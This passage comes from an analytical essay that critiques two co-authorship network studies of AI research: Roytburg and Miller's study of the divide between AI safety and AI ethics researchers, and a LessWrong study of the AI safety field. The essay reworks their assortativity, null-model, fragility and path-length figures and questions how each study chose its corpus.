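The keywords classify some topics oddly. "Explainability" is a safety keyword, so a paper on explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants would count as pure safety unless it also matched an ethics keyword. "Hate speech" is an ethics keyword, although the language model's instructions gave research on making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety. The safety authors in this study also include many people who work on robustness or verification and may have no connection with the alignment community.

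### What the 83 per cent figure counts

The main result is an in-group share of 83.1 per cent for the 4,564 authors. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The share is 73.5 per cent for safety alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics alone.

This interpretation can't be right, because under the study's labels a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. Their joint paper would have to match only safety keywords for the safety author to be pure, and only ethics keywords for the ethics author to be pure. If the count covered only pure authors, the in-group share would therefore be 100 per cent.

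Mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the network, must therefore be in the count. The published figures suggest how they got there. Each link between the groups counts against both of the separate shares. A share of 73.5 per cent for safety means 0.735/0.265, or 2.77, links within safety for every link between the groups. For ethics, the same calculation gives 2.14. If there are only two groups, the overall share is

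(2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

This matches the published figure exactly. Roytburg and Miller give nine more sets of shares, for networks of papers and for networks with some authors removed. The same formula reproduces the overall share in each set to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so the count seems to have had no mixed category. Each mixed author was probably assigned to the field that supplied most of their keywords, although Roytburg and Miller do not say so.

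The figure then means that 83.1 per cent of links join people who lean towards the same field, which is a much weaker claim. Someone whose papers contain six safety keywords and five ethics keywords would count as a safety researcher, and their work with other safety researchers would count as evidence of insularity.

Even so, the share is well above chance. The figures imply that safety authors have about 55 per cent of the link ends, so random linking would give an in-group share of about 51 per cent. The assortativity coefficient, which divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, is therefore about 0.66. For comparison, Newman calculated 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, and 0.59 for American college football teams, which mostly play other teams in their own conference.

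### Labels that come from shared papers

Part of that 0.66 comes from how authors were labeled. Co-authors all receive their paper's keywords, so the paper that links them also makes their labels more alike.

Labelling authors by the field of most of their papers can make them appear to prefer co-authors from their own field when they have no such preference. Suppose every author writes three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and chooses co-authors without regard to subject. Each author's label is the field of at least two of their papers. If two people share one paper, each has that paper's label unless both of their other papers are about the opposite field, which has a probability of 1/4. They therefore have the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two people with no joint paper. The in-group share would equal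 this higher figure, and the assortativity coefficient would be 0.25.

Roytburg and Miller report that the in-group share is significantly higher than in both of their null models, but don't give either model's average. Neither model can correct for this problem, because shuffling the authors' labels and rewiring the links both break the connection between a label and the papers it came from. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out each author's label again. The real share would probably still be higher than the shuffled one, since 83 per cent is well above the 62.5 per cent in the example, but the gap would be smaller than with the current null models.

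The network of papers, which links two papers if they share an author, is less divided. Its in-group share is 71.2 per cent, which corresponds to an assortativity coefficient of about 0.40. More than half of the links that involve a safety paper join it to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a few bridge authors who make the literature look more integrated than its authors are. But a prolific author creates a link between every pair of their own papers, so both networks could accurately represent the same authors.

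The corpus also leaves out many co-authorships. Two people who have written several papers together on image recognition, but none on safety or ethics, count as unconnected. Roytburg and Miller had already collected more than 95,000 other papers from the same conferences, which they could have used to check whether safety and ethics researchers work together on other subjects.

### How much depends on a few authors

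Roytburg and Miller say that contact between the fields depends on a few authors and is extremely fragile. Most of this dependence remains when the labels are shuffled, so it has little to do with the two fields. To test fragility, they removed the best-connected authors and measured bridge concentration again. The table gives the share of shortest paths between the fields that run through the top 1 or 5 per cent of authors.

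| Authors removed | Top 1%, real | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, links rewired | Top 5%, real | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

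Their figures contradict their conclusion that connectivity collapses far faster in the real network than in the null models. After 100 removals, the share for the top 1 per cent is zero in the real network and in both null models. The share for the top 5 per cent falls by 37 percentage points over the whole test in the real network, compared with 39 points when the labels are shuffled and 59 when the links are rewired.

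The zeros probably come from the method. The top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, so removing 100 authors removes all of them, and Roytburg and Miller do not seem to have chosen a new top 1 per cent from those who remained. They may have removed authors in a slightly different order from the one they used to pick the top group, which would explain why 13.2 per cent is left after 50 removals. The fall in the other columns could have the same cause, since the top 5 per cent is about 228 people and the test removes up to 200.

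A fair test of fragility would measure how many safety and ethics researchers can still reach each other after the removals. The in-group share, which rises from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent when the 400 best-connected authors are removed, is indirect evidence. These authors evidently supply more than their share of the links between the fields, perhaps because people with many papers have more opportunities to write on both subjects.

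The abstract also wrongly attributes more than 85 per cent of bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers. The 88.1 per cent in the table is for the top 5 per cent of authors. The error is still in the version published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The figure is 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so "more than 85 per cent" would also be true of two groups picked at random from this network.

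Other research networks also depend on a few well-connected members. In a large archive of physics preprints, Newman found that, on average, 64 per cent of the shortest paths from other scientists to a given scientist run through one of that person's collaborators, and 98 per cent run through the top ten. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern among universities with AI projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where a few universities connect the different clusters. These studies use different measures, so they can't show whether AI safety and ethics depend more on a few people than other fields do, but they do show that concentration alone is not a sign of a schism.

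### Steps between safety and ethics researchers

The remaining evidence concerns path length. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. They interpret the difference as a structural barrier between the fields. The 2025 version of the paper also gives figures for pairs in the same field, which the published version omits:

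| Pairs within | Safety-safety | Ethics-ethics | Safety-ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is more likely to be connected within five co-authorship steps to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The more likely explanation is that ethics researchers have fewer co-authors, since a barrier between the fields can't explain this pattern. The full dataset has about 3.4 pure safety authors per pure safety paper but only 2.5 pure ethics authors per pure ethics paper, which suggests that ethics teams are smaller. The keyword filter also missed more ethics papers than safety papers, and each missing paper removes links between ethics researchers.

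The 21.5 per cent baseline also seems too high. Shuffling labels doesn't change the network, so on average the shuffled figure should equal the share of all author pairs within five steps of each other. For the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors alone, the table implies a share of 18.6 per cent. Safety researchers would have to make up about five-sixths of the authors for the share to reach 21.5 per cent.

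One possible explanation is that the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors. These authors are probably better connected, because people who write many papers are more likely to have used both kinds of keyword. With 18.6 per cent as the baseline, the gap between the fields shrinks from 4.6 percentage points to 1.7.

Short co-authorship paths give better evidence of a divide than long ones. Safety-ethics pairs are less often connected within three steps than pairs in either field. Some of this difference may result from how authors are labelled, because pure authors from different fields can't be co-authors, which would put them one step apart. At seven steps, the difference between safety-ethics pairs and the average for the two fields is one percentage point and not statistically significant.

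### Explaining the divide

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments keep the fields apart. Some ethics researchers argue that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws money and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Some engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too general to guide the design of a model. A co-authorship network can't show whether these disagreements discourage researchers from working together or whether the researchers just have different training, employers and conferences.

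The paper concludes that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields overlap in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same problems in both literatures, which supports the claim of overlap. But researchers who work on the same problem can still disagree about what would solve it, which is an intellectual barrier.

Roytburg and Miller propose, among other remedies, conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. This would automatically lower the in-group share, even if the coauthors divided the work and learned little from each other. Judging whether such a track had worked would therefore require another measure, such as whether its authors cited the other field more often in their later papers.

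### A network from 200 hand-picked papers

The LessWrong study covers AI safety without a separate ethics group. Thieser and her co-author wanted a corpus representing the work that people in the field consider most important. They started with landmark papers from 2015 to 2025. They found more by following discussions on social media and forums and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers, then compared their list with four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook's references. The final corpus contains 200 papers by 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

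More than 95 per cent of the authors belong to the largest connected group in the co-authorship network. Within it, university and company researchers form distinct clusters, connected by a small group of people who have worked at more than one kind of institution. The study concludes that AI safety is more a trading zone than a unified field, with institutions exchanging knowledge, money and computing power but keeping their independence.

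The size of the giant component is unsurprising. Newman found giant components with between 57 and 93 per cent of the authors in his databases, and the lowest figure came from a computer science database with poor coverage. The LessWrong corpus also has at least nine authors per paper on average, so a single shared author can join two large teams. Searching for a prominent researcher's papers finds papers that share an author, so the collection method also helped to connect the network.

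The evidence about people with several affiliations has a similar weakness. They make up less than 10 per cent of the authors but more than 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through a person. Someone with only one paper in the corpus always has a betweenness of zero, because all their co-authors are already linked to one another. Fewer than a quarter of authors are above the 75th percentile, probably because so many tie at zero. People with one paper have also had little opportunity to show a change of employer. A fairer comparison would match people who moved with people who stayed and have the same number of papers.

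A second network links institutions instead of people. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, it adds ln(1 + *ab*) to the link between them. A ten-author paper split evenly between two institutions adds 3.3, while one split nine to one adds 2.3. The giant component contains 95.6 per cent of the institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities are more central, so the study describes the companies as relatively insular.

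The assortativity coefficient of the institutional network is 0.087. The post doesn't name the groups behind this figure, but they appear to be types of institution, such as university, company or non-profit organisation. If chance alone would put half of the links between institutions of the same type, a coefficient of 0.087 means that the actual share is about 54 per cent. Institutions therefore show little preference for collaborating with their own type.

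This is consistent with the finding that the companies are insular, because a paper written entirely by one company's staff adds no link to the institutional network. If a company published 90 papers alone and 10 with universities, all its links would go to universities, which would lower the assortativity. The share of each institution's papers with outside co-authors would measure insularity more directly.

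### Objections to the corpus

Several readers of the post thought the corpus was too small. One recommended adding all the safety papers from fellowship programmes, which pair junior researchers with mentors from other institutions. One such programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader thought these programmes might also explain why universities look so central, since fellows and mentors may list a university affiliation even when a fellowship organised the work.

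Thieser and her co-author replied that a larger and less selective corpus would be an important check, and said they planned to try one. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the results in such a varied field. They also accepted that the centrality of universities might be an artefact and said they would look at how they had recorded affiliations.

Another commenter, josh l, objected that the corpus reflects what a few communities and teachers regard as essential reading, and that this affects the conclusions. He noted that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" alone, and suggested adding a citation network. Thieser answered that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinion, which was why they had asked for feedback.

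A corpus of essential reading is a reasonable choice for studying the field's best-known researchers but a poor one for measuring fragmentation, because the network would omit any group that the compilers and the reading lists overlooked. Starting from the papers that cite "Concrete Problems" would also create a bias, because it would leave out groups that don't cite that paper.

The study also doesn't compare AI safety with another field, so it can't show whether the pattern it found is unusual. Thieser said that she and her co-author wanted to add a comparison, possibly with research on AI capabilities or an unrelated technology such as blockchain. They promised a follow-up with a corrected corpus, but Thieser's LessWrong profile doesn't list one.

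### Why the two studies are compatible

The same network can have an in-group share of 83 per cent and a giant component with 95 per cent of the authors. In the Porto and Leeds example, one joint paper put everyone in the giant component, though 99 per cent of the links stayed within a city. The two studies also divide researchers differently. Roytburg and Miller separate safety from ethics, while the LessWrong study seems to separate types of institution. A safety researcher at a company who writes only with safety researchers at universities would raise the in-group share in the first study and lower the assortativity in the second.

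The studies differ more on how well safety researchers are connected to one another. If 95 per cent of authors are in one component, about 90 per cent of all pairs have a path between them. In Roytburg and Miller's network, only 40.0 per cent of pairs of safety researchers are within seven steps of each other, although longer paths will connect some of the others.

The choice of papers could explain most of this difference. Roytburg and Miller's keyword search included people who work on explainability or formal verification and may never have met anyone from the alignment community. The LessWrong corpus consists of well-known papers, many of them found by searching for the same people.

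Applying both divisions to one corpus would settle the matter. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, so someone could add each author's type of institution and calculate the assortativity coefficient by field and by institution type in the same network. Running the calculation once with all safety papers and once with only those on alignment would show how much the result depends on what counts as AI safety.
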